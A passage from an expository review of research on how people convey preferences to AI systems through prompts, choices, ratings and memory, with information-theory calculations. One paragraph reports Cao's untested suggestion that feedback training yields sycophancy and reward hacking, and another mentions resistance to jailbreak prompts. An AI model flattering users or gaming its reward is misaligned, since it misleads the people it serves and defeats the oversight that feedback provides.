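| Tastes follow a bell curve and people can work alone at a fixed cost | The variance always stays above some positive level |
| Everyone uses the AI, but λ falls toward zero | Full variety can return if λ falls fast enough. If tastes are bounded and λ falls slowly, variety can disappear first |

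When tastes are bounded, the benefit anyone can get from writing is limited, but the amount of writing needed to move the AI keeps rising, so eventually even the person with the most unusual tastes gives up. Without a bound, someone always finds the default bad enough to keep explaining. Castro and colleagues believe that the variance still approaches zero when tastes follow a bell curve, but they haven't proved it. Simulations can't settle the question because a computer has to cut off extreme tastes, which makes them bounded.

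People who choose to work alone put their real tastes back into the training data. In the simulations, this restores variety and makes the AI useful to unusual people again. They then return to it, and the decline starts over.

Developers wouldn't normally train a model only on the previous model's results. When Castro and colleagues added some original human work in each round of their simulation, whose work they added mattered more than how much. Work from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance at 0.57, while work from the most typical 50 percent kept it at only 0.05 because it mostly repeated what the AI already produced.

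### Stating a preference and showing it

In Castro and colleagues' model, everyone knows their own taste and can describe it as precisely as they like if they make the effort. Ellis and Huang (*Should I State or Should I Show?*, 2026) tested how well people describe their preferences when they instruct an AI.

In their online experiment, American adults first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each lottery offered sums of money with given probabilities. Participants then wrote a prompt explaining how an AI should choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new but similar pairs. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these choices would be the test, so participants had no reason to stick to what they had written.

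Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted text into them. For each of the remaining 267, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predict the new choices twice, once given the 13 earlier choices and once given the prompt.

| What Claude received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
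| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant and held for both easy and difficult pairs. Two choices from informative pairs were enough to match a prompt. An easy pair, in which one lottery is plainly better, reveals little because nearly everyone chooses the same lottery. Claude used the 13 choices about as well as a standard economic model of risk-taking, which predicted 75 percent of the new choices.

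The design isolates the message well because the person, the AI and the new lotteries are the same in each comparison, and only the information differs. A conflict of interest is unlikely to explain the gap, since the AI has no evident stake in which lottery someone plays and the bonus rewarded people for informative prompts.

The prompts that Claude wrote show that a written description can carry almost all the information in the choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. But Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and the experiment gave people little reason to write that much. The bonus was drawn from four sets of decisions, and people's prompts affected at most two of them. A prompt that got three more choices in a hundred right would therefore have changed the decision that paid out at most 1.5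 percent of the time. Some people may have been unable to say more, and others may have sensibly stopped, as users do in Castro and colleagues' model.

When a person's own prompt was more like Claude's version, predictions from her prompt and predictions from her choices were closer in accuracy. But this similarity explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap, so we can learn little from it about why a particular prompt failed.

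### Whose preferences are hard to describe

Results for individual people varied widely around the average. Choices were the better predictor for 46 percent of people, prompts were better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for 27 percent. Some of this variation is probably chance, because with only 13 test choices, one lucky prediction raises accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

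A more systematic difference appeared among people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent decisions under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory they should choose the same way in both. People could make this kind of reversal at four points in the experiment.

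Among people with no reversals, choices and prompts predicted about equally well. With each additional reversal, prompts were 4.1 percentage points less accurate and choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with reversals have more complex preferences. Someone who follows the theory only has to convey how much she values different sums of money. Someone who doesn't may also have to explain how she feels about certainty and small chances, which she may never have thought about even though her choices reflect it.

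People were poor at judging which method suited them. When they had to give the AI either their choices or their prompt, only 56 percent picked the better one, excluding ties, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the one they expected to do at least as well, so the problem was their expectations. The difference between the two was often a single lottery, but people thought it was much larger, so they didn't see the decision as a close one.

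Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar main results. Prompts that GPT wrote from people's choices led to 71 percent accuracy, no better than the people's own prompts. GPT's accuracy rose to 74 percent when it received the prompts Claude had written, so it could evidently use a good description but was worse at writing one.

The two models also differed when a person's prompt and choices pointed to different lotteries. Given both the prompt and the choices, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT 49 percent. Two AI systems with the same information about a person could therefore make different decisions for her.

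A gap of three points in lottery choices doesn't show how much people lose when they write prompts for other tasks. Claude predicted 65 percent of the choices without knowing anything about the person, and prompts already provided two-thirds of the improvement that choices made possible. The measure also counts every wrong prediction equally, even if the person was almost indifferent between the lotteries. A lottery is fully described on the screen, but someone who wants a wedding speech has to supply names, stories and family conflicts to avoid, and her past choices may contain none of this. For such a task, a prompt could easily be more useful than two past choices, or even 13.

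### Skill at giving instructions

People who want the same thing from an AI also differ in how well they instruct it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used car. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere and the buyer could find one for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Every participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulations, and earned more if their agents won a larger share.

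The buyer and the seller have opposite interests, but each agent has the same interest as the person who instructed it. Because Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal, differences in taste shouldn't affect the outcome. Yet the results varied at least as much as in negotiations between people. Personal characteristics such as demographics and personality explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents couldn't see them. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63 percent.

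Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI so that it serves one's goal. In the car negotiation, participants had to think of a good bargaining strategy as well as describe it. Someone who negotiates badly in person might write a clear prompt for a bad plan. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence about how much information gets lost between a person and an AI.

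Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a small trial, had a different result. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded the items without consulting the employees again. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. A stronger model, however, got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying.

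These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate tone from information. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they gave in the interview. What sellers told Claude about their items affected the results more than their instructions about style, which mostly made no difference. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the trial can't show how much prompting matters in general.

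One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard that he already owned. Anthropic rightly regarded this as a surprisingly accurate guess about his taste, but the agent would have chosen differently if it had been told that he already owned one.

### Requirements that nobody stated

An AI has to guess what a prompt leaves out, and it may guess correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often it does. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other ten. They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

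When a prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which the models met it fell by an average of 22.6 percent. But in 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. The models guessed 70.7 percent of formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 percent of conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Most users want similar formatting, so a model with a good prior can guess it, but conditional requirements depend on the particular case and are much harder to guess.

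Developers of real applications don't seem to know which requirements they need to state in their prompts. Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that the models met 65.2 percent of them even when they were left unstated. The developers were writing out requirements that the models would have met anyway, much as if the pump salesman paid for a message each time a client wanted pump A.

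A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When a new version of the model came out, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a drop of more than 20 percent in how often the model met them. After one update, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. It is as if the pump firm's salesman left out the same details as before, but a new engineer had a different idea of the usual pump.

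Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, the models' success on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent, and the smaller Llama model did worst. Choosing which requirements to state worked best. Methods that took account of the individual requirements raised accuracy by 4.8 percent on average, and one of them also made prompts 43 percent shorter.

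All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones probably guess more requirements and handle longer lists, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between common and conditional requirements should last longer, because even a more capable model can't infer facts about the user without evidence.

### Three causes of the same bad result

Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with a very long layover. Her prompt might have failed in any of three ways.

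She may simply not have mentioned layovers. She knew she disliked them and could have said so in five words, but it didn't occur to her or didn't seem worth the effort. Asking her would reveal this at once, as would a saved note from an earlier trip. Other examples are the unstated requirements in Yang and colleagues' experiment and the users who accept the default in Castro and colleagues' model.

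Or she may have been unable to say what she wanted. How many hours she would wait to save $200 might depend on the airport, the time of night and whether she has to work the next day. She would recognize a good itinerary if she saw one, but she has no rule to write down, and she may not have decided some of what she wants. Asking her to write more won't help much, but having her choose among a few real itineraries might, as Ellis and Huang's results suggest.

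Or she may have written "no long layovers" and got one anyway, because the AI misread the instruction or lost track of it among her others. She can check whether the prompt was at fault by giving it to another model or a careful human reader. If they choose a sensible flight, the prompt was probably good enough. Ellis and Huang did something similar when they gave GPT the prompts that Claude had written. They found that GPT had difficulty writing the descriptions, not reading them.

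More information from the user won't necessarily correct a misreading. If the traveller adds another paragraph after every bad itinerary, she may even make things worse, because her sentence about layovers becomes easier to miss.

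## How much an AI can learn from sparse feedback

A traveller who can't describe which layovers she would accept can still pick the better of two itineraries. Developers rely on the same kind of judgment when they ask people to compare two AI answers or rate one. Such judgments take little effort, but each carries very little information.

### The information in one judgment

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and less if the AI can partly predict it. If one outcome has probability p, the most the choice can carry is its entropy,

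H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the AI is already 90 percent sure that the traveller will pick the cheaper itinerary, her choice carries at most 0.47 bits.

Mistakes reduce the information further. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely but 10 percent of choices flip at random, perhaps because people click too quickly. Each choice then carries 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits.

A rating on a five-star scale can carry up to 2.32 bits if every rating is equally common, but it often carries less. If 80 percent of people give five stars and the rest are spread evenly over the other four ratings, a rating carries at most 1.12 bits.

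Suppose the AI has to work out ten yes-or-no facts about the traveller's wishes, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. Identifying the right combination takes 10 bits, so ten perfect comparisons are enough if each one halves the number of combinations that remain. If 10 percent of her choices flip at random, each comparison gives at most about 0.53 bits, so even the best plan needs about 10/0.53, or 19, comparisons to identify the combination reliably. A simpler plan is to ask about each fact several times and go with the majority answer.

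| Times the AI asks about each fact | Total comparisons | Chance of getting all ten facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 9 | 90 | 99% |

### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns a shortage of bits into a minimum chance of error. If there are M equally likely situations and the feedback carries I bits about them, the chance of picking the wrong one is at least

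1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible situations and one perfect comparison, this bound gives an error probability of at least 0.8. The actual probability is about 0.998, because the comparison leaves 512 candidates and the AI must guess among them.

| Perfect comparisons | Fano's minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

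The formula above simplifies the inequality, but the full version raises the first figure only from 0.8 to about 0.84. Most of the gap remains because the inequality has to hold for every kind of message that carries one bit. For example, an informant might name one of the 1,024 situations, being right 16 percent of the time and otherwise naming a wrong one at random. That message also carries about one bit, and an AI that follows it is wrong 84 percent of the time. A comparison has only two outcomes, so it can lead the AI to at most two different guesses. A low value from Fano's inequality therefore doesn't mean that an AI can achieve a low error.

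The chance of an exact match can also understate how useful feedback is. In the drive-shaft example, a single error-free message of "short" or "long" reduced the squared-error loss by three-quarters, although the engineer almost never cut the shaft to exactly the right length.

### Judgement and expression

Cao (2025) uses Fano's inequality in *The Alignment Bottleneck* to argue that limited human feedback keeps an AI's errors from falling below a certain level. The paper is a single-author preprint without experiments, so its conclusions depend on how well its mathematical model describes real feedback.

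In the model, what a person wants passes through two stages before it reaches the AI. She first forms a judgement and then expresses it, for example as a rating. The AI sees only the expression and the public context. Information lost in forming the judgement can't be restored by expressing it, so the information that reaches the AI can't exceed the capacity of the stage with the lower capacity.

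Someone who can distinguish eight levels of quality has up to three bits to convey, but a thumbs-up button can carry only one. A finer scale would let her convey more. It wouldn't help someone who can barely tell which of two long contracts is better, because her judgement limits the feedback more than the scale does. She might need more time or a summary of the differences.

To get a minimum loss, Cao considers M possible targets, meaning M different things the person might want. Each target has a matching action that costs at most ε, and acting on the wrong target costs at least ε + Δ. If all targets are equally likely and C is the average capacity of the narrower stage in bits, the expected loss is at least

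(ε + Δ)·(1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero if this is negative. If a wrong action costs 1 and the right one costs nothing, this is Fano's inequality again, with a minimum of 0.8 for one bit and 1,024 targets. Getting the loss down to 0.1 would take at least 8 bits. With about a million targets (2²⁰), it would take at least 17. Cao treats log M as a measure of how complex people's values are, and concludes that an AI serving more varied values needs feedback that carries more information.

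### Can more labels beat the bound?

The formula doesn't include the number of labels, or pieces of feedback, so Cao concludes that collecting more of them can't lower the minimum if capacity and the complexity of values stay the same.

Whether this claim is correct depends on what the additional labels are about. In the theorem, the AI receives one feedback signal about a target and then has to act. The claim is correct for Cao's dataset, where every label concerns a new target, drawn independently of the others. The AI may learn from a million earlier labels how people usually express their judgements, but it learns nothing from them about what the next person wants.

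Now suppose one person labels the same lasting preference n times and her mistakes are independent. The labels together can carry up to n·C bits, so the same proof gives a minimum loss of

(ε + Δ)·(1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M)

With 1,024 targets and 0.53 bits per label, this minimum error reaches zero at 17 labels. The actual error is still above zero at that point, but it approaches zero as labels accumulate, as it did when the AI asked about each fact several times. Cao's claim therefore doesn't apply to a preference that stays the same.

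Repeating comparisons can still fail if the person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose she believes that longer reports are more careful and so always prefers them. After a hundred comparisons, the AI will know her judgement very precisely but will have learned nothing more about which reports would serve her best. Cao assumes that judgements are independent from one label to the next, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. In the two-stage model, repeating the second stage can't repair a fixed error in the first. Labels from other people may help if they don't share her belief.

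Cao also suggests that an AI trained hard on feedback will start to fit the quirks of the feedback once it has extracted the useful information. This might help explain sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The explanation is plausible, but Cao doesn't test it in the preprint.

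### Lasting and fresh information

Because lasting information stays the same from task to task, an AI can collect it a little at a time, but someone has to supply fresh information for each task.

Suppose a manager asks an AI for a report every week. The ideal number of pages depends on her taste, which lasts, and on how busy the week is, which is fresh. Managers' tastes follow a bell curve with variance 3, and weekly circumstances follow one with variance 1. After each report, she says exactly how long it should have been. The AI's expected squared error on the report after n rounds of feedback is

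1 / (1/3 + n) + 1

| Earlier reports with feedback | Error from not knowing her taste | Error from not knowing the week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |

Feedback on the first report removes more than half of the total error, but even years of feedback can't bring the error below 1, because she comments on each report after the week it was for is over. To reduce the rest of the error, she has to mention in her prompt how busy she is.

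Lasting information accumulates only if the AI keeps it. If the AI forgets everything between conversations, the manager has to explain her taste again every week. Old feedback also loses value if her taste changes.

### Choosing what to compare

An AI can learn much more from a few comparisons if it chooses them well. Suppose the amount a traveller would pay to avoid an hour's layover is equally likely to be any of 1,024 levels, and each choice she makes between two itineraries shows whether her level is above or below some point. If the AI always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten perfect answers identify her level. If it picks ten points at random, about 171 levels remain on average. Identifying her level with random comparisons would take about 1,500 of them on average.

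The first random comparison provides 0.72 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the best-chosen comparison. Later random comparisons provide less because they mostly test points that earlier answers have already settled. Ellis and Huang's easy lottery pairs revealed little for a similar reason.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to the design of app screens. The method predicts what a new user will like from comparisons that earlier users have labelled, giving some users' judgments more weight than others'. It sets these weights by asking the new user to compare a few pairs of screens, each time choosing the pair whose answer should leave the least uncertainty on average.

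An AI answering one request may not need to learn all of the user's preferences. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a pool of answers, typically 20, and the user compares pairs of them until the model can pick one. Identifying the best of 20 answers takes at most 4.3 bits, however complicated the user's preferences are.

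A knockout tournament among 20 answers would take 19 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single answer. UserAlign, a method by Pădurean and colleagues, needs fewer. They assume that a user's taste is a weighted combination of an answer's features, so a choice between two answers also gives information about the other 18. In each round, UserAlign compares the current favourite with the answer that might beat it by the largest margin, given the user's choices so far. It stops when no answer could be much better than the favourite.

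UserAlign also needs fewer comparisons because it treats the user's choices as free of mistakes. Each choice rules out every taste that would have led to the opposite choice, so one careless click can rule out the user's real taste. If each choice has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 35 percent. Pădurean and colleagues also analyse a version that allows for mistakes. It finds a nearly optimal answer with high probability but needs more comparisons.

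### What pooled feedback hides

Developers usually train a reward model on many people's comparisons of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers use the scores to train an AI or to choose among its answers. Pooling the comparisons helps the reward model learn what people have in common, but the data usually leave out who made each comparison and why.

Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects people's feedback but doesn't appear in the training data, such as their tastes or circumstances. If the manager prefers short reports in busy weeks and long ones in quiet weeks, a record of her choices without the dates will look inconsistent. Some seemingly random error in feedback may therefore be the effect of unrecorded information.

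*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model for both users gives the two answers about the same score, as it would if neither user cared. An AI that relies on these scores might choose either style, and one user will get the wrong one. If the AI had a record of which user made each choice, one reliable comparison from each would be enough to give both what they want.

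When there are more than two answers, the result depends on the pooling method. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning implicitly combines people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point each time someone ranks it above another answer. Suppose people rank three answers as follows.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
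|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

Answer A gets an average of 1.2 points, B gets 1.4 and C gets 0.4. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. If developers had left out C, A would have won. B may still be the better compromise if the other 40 percent dislike A intensely, but the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels.

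Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that the data leave out something important. When applied to chatbot training data, the method detected hidden context and made the resulting model significantly harder to manipulate with prompts meant to get around its safety training. But an AI that knows people disagree about formal answers still needs information from or about the current user to know whether she wants one.

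### How many labels personalization needs

A personalized reward model gives the same answer different scores for different users. Each user provides little feedback, so most methods also learn common patterns in preferences from other users' feedback. The model then only has to learn from a new user's few labels how her preferences differ from those patterns.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports how well one such model predicted users' choices after it received between one and four of their earlier comparisons.

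| Comparisons per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three comparisons were much better than one, and a fourth didn't help. The proposed explanation is that three are the fewest that can show whether a preference is consistent. But the result comes from one model on one dataset, and the model was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. It may have been unable to use the fourth comparison.

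Three yes-or-no answers can sort users into at most eight groups. The questions people ask and the answers the model shows them may reveal more, but a model that works from so little must get most of its knowledge of people's tastes elsewhere. *P-GenRM* also tested adding prototypes, which represent common types of user, to each user's labels. With 50 prototypes, accuracy on a second dataset, PRISM, rose from 65.3 to 67.5 percent, and it was slightly lower with more prototypes. On the original dataset, the gain was no larger than the reported margins of error.

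Other researchers use far more labels per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 comparisons for each user in the training data and 50 for each new user in its tests on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers chose these numbers to represent limited feedback, so the tests don't show that a new user has to supply that many. Few people would make even 50 comparisons before using a product.

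*PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more from each label. It estimates a user's preferences from a few labelled comparisons, then predicts how she would judge a large collection of unlabelled answers and trains on these predictions as well. The predictions can't contain anything new about her, since they come from her original labels and from data unrelated to her. They can help the model apply its estimate of her preferences to more kinds of answer, but they can also spread an early error in that estimate.

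### One reward for a whole task

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. In many current systems, the only reward is a pass or fail at the end of a task. This result carries one bit of information if the model passes half the time, and less if it is easier to predict. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives 0.81 bits when the model passes two attempts in eight and 0.54 bits when it passes one in eight.

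The essay *bits per sample* compares learning from sparse feedback with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer. If the model had assigned that answer probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits of information.

| Chance that the model gives the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 0.54 |
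| 1 in 4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the model almost always fails, another failure teaches it almost nothing, so developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model that already succeeds fairly often. On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as a reward, because anyone who sees the answer can also tell whether the model's attempt was correct. The essay concludes that a reward carries more when the model passes more than half the time, but this compares an average with the surprise of one particular outcome.

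When a model is rewarded only at the end of a task, longer tasks give it less information per token (a word or part of a word). According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a model learning to predict text gets roughly 3 bits from each token late in training. If it has to write 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and on tasks that take a million tokens it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Partial credit would help, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

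Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' abilities in mathematics and programming, even though it gives them little feedback. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason, received at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, from 5.3 million attempts. In Thinking Machines' own experiments on mathematics problems, rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on to a model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, worked as well as training the whole model. The smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store everything the rewards could have taught it.

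Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 parameters (208 bits) in a model with 7.6 billion. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. On a set of school problems, the model scored 91 percent when 13 parameters were trained with reinforcement learning and 83 percent when they were trained on worked solutions.

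A worked solution contains far more information than a pass or fail, but much of it concerns wording and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from solutions has to store these details too because it has no way to separate them from what matters. Over many attempts, rewards single out whatever makes success more likely. They also note that the models they used may have been trained on similar problems earlier. If so, the 208 bits may mainly have brought out skills the model already had.

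*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, argues that a few bits of feedback can be enough when they concern exactly the right thing and the model is already close to the behaviour the developers want, though not to teach a model language from scratch. In the terms of team theory, a receiver with a good prior needs only a short message.

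Information about how to solve mathematics problems stays useful, so developers can collect it over millions of attempts. A single user can provide far less feedback about herself. If she rates one answer a day and is satisfied 90 percent of the time, her ratings carry at most about 170 bits in a year. A written correction can carry much more than a rating. At Ord's rough figure of 3 bits per token, a sentence of 20 tokens carries about 60 bits, as much as four months of her ratings. Some of those bits will only reflect her phrasing, but a sentence like "I never read the appendix" also gives the AI a reason, which it would otherwise have to guess from a long series of ratings.

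## How an agent infers what the message leaves out

If a manager writes only "same as last week, but shorter," an AI that has last week's report may know almost exactly what she wants, but one without it has to guess. An agent can also learn what she wants from her choice of words and from watching what she does.

### Coding for a receiver who already knows something

In the standard example of side information, the sender and the receiver each have a string of three binary digits, and both know that the strings differ in at most one place. The sender wants the receiver to learn her string, but she can't see the receiver's.

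Sending the whole string takes three bits, but two are enough if the sender groups the eight possible strings into four pairs of opposites and sends the name of the pair: 000/111, 001/110, 010/101 or 100/011. If her string is 101, she names the pair 010/101. A receiver who has 100 can infer that the sender's string is 101, because 100 differs from 101 in one place and from 010 in two. This always works, because the strings in a pair differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one place of the receiver's.

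A sender who could see the receiver's string would still have to distinguish four possibilities: no difference, or a difference in one of the three places. If these are equally likely, that also takes two bits, so a sender who can't see the receiver's string needs no more bits than one who can.

David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that the same is true much more generally. If a receiver has side information y about a situation s, the sender needs on average only H(s | y) bits, the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has used y. The sender only has to know how s and y are related, not y, but she may have to encode a long run of situations together. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv then found the fewest bits that keep the average loss below a given level when the receiver only needs an approximate answer. In that case the sender can need more bits than if she knew y, though not for Gaussian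 quantities under squared-error loss.

A manager who comments on her weekly reports could send less information to an AI that remembers those comments. The variance of her ideal report length was 4 before any feedback and about 1.1 after ten reports. To bring the squared error down to 0.1, she would have to send at least 2.66 bits a week to an AI that remembers nothing and 1.73 to one that remembers her comments on all ten reports. Even an AI that knew her taste perfectly would need 1.66 bits a week, because her circumstances are new each week.

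The pairs also show how side information can mislead the receiver. If the sender has 101 and the receiver has 110, the strings differ in two places, which both members think is impossible. The receiver picks 010, which is wrong in every digit, so he would have done better to ignore the message and keep his own string.

### Files, histories and stored memory

By 2026, many AI assistants can read a user's files, search her earlier conversations and keep notes about her between sessions. In coding theory, all of this is side information, and it lets her write shorter prompts. People usually point to something the AI has, as in "use the format from the March report". This works only if the AI has the report and can find it.

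The studies already described give mixed evidence on whether such context improves results. A record of past choices helped the AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment, and a few earlier comparisons helped the model in *P-GenRM*, though the gain soon levelled off.

More context made results worse for Guo and Spiess's simulated reader and for the language models that Yang and colleagues tested. These results suggest that choosing what to retrieve can matter as much as how much an AI stores. However, the studies didn't test the memory features of current assistants, and newer models probably handle long inputs better.

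A perfectly aligned agent that handles information well can't lose, on average, from having more of it, so a loss of this kind must come from using it badly. One likely mistake is trusting an old note too much. A note from last year might record that a manager likes short reports, with a 20 percent chance that her taste has since changed. An AI that follows the note will then choose the right length 80 percent of the time. This helps if the AI would be right only 70 percent of the time from her new prompt alone. If the prompt alone would make it right 90 percent of the time, the note adds nothing, and trusting it over the prompt lowers the AI's accuracy to 80 percent.

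Stored context is also limited to what somebody recorded. An agent shopping for a snowboard would find no file showing that its user had decided the day before to give up snowboarding.

### A person who acts to teach

Listeners learn from a speaker's choice of words as well as from the words' literal meaning. Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior*, give the example "You may step forward when your number is called." This doesn't literally forbid anyone to step forward earlier, but listeners understand that they shouldn't, because a speaker who didn't mind could have said "at any time". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference conversational implicature.

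The same reasoning applies to actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and an AI who receive the same payoff, although only the person knows what it depends on. The AI starts with a prior about this and updates it as it watches her act. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a person's goal from her behaviour, but it assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, she can give up a little immediate payoff to show the AI what she wants.

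In one example, a person and an AI make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person knows θ, while the AI knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51. A person who considers only her own two items makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The AI concludes that θ is somewhere above one-half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, but the AI learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 on her own items gains the pair about 4.1.

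Making one of each is best when the pair's total of 51 is more than the 92θ or 92(1 − θ) they would get from specializing. This holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Her choice carries about 1.39 bits on average when she takes the AI into account, compared with 1 bit when she ignores it. Teaching changes what she does only when her tastes are balanced, which is 11 percent of cases. The gain is large in those cases and zero in the rest, so the average payoff rises only from 69.0 to 69.3.

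Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulations where an AI had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. A demonstrator who ignored the AI went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the AI learned little about the rest of the map. One who considered what the AI would learn might visit two good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen goals, the second kind of demonstration led to better results on every measure. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found similar behaviour in larger problems in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated person taught, the AI interpreted her actions as teaching, and the payoff rose.

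All these people were simulated. The best pair of rules also assumes that the person and the AI can coordinate perfectly in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the plan.

### When the person isn't teaching

An AI that expects a person to be teaching it will read meaning into choices that weren't meant to convey any. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person who can reach her destination equally fast over grass or pavement, and an AI that watches her to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a "literal" person, who isn't thinking about the AI, is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. An AI that expects teaching will therefore wrongly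 conclude that the grass is forbidden when a literal person happens to take the pavement.

Now the AI sees her walk on the pavement. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an AI that expects a literal person lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that expects teaching lowers it to zero. The table gives the average squared error in the AI's probability for each combination.

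| What the person does | What the AI expects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaches | Literal behaviour | 0.056 |
| Acts literally | Literal behaviour | 0.167 |
| Acts literally | Teaching | 0.250 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations have this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the AI share a payoff. The proof uses only two facts. An AI that correctly expects how the person will behave does at least as well as one that expects something else. When the AI expects literal behaviour, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. Expecting teaching from a literal person is therefore at least as bad a mistake as taking a teacher literally.

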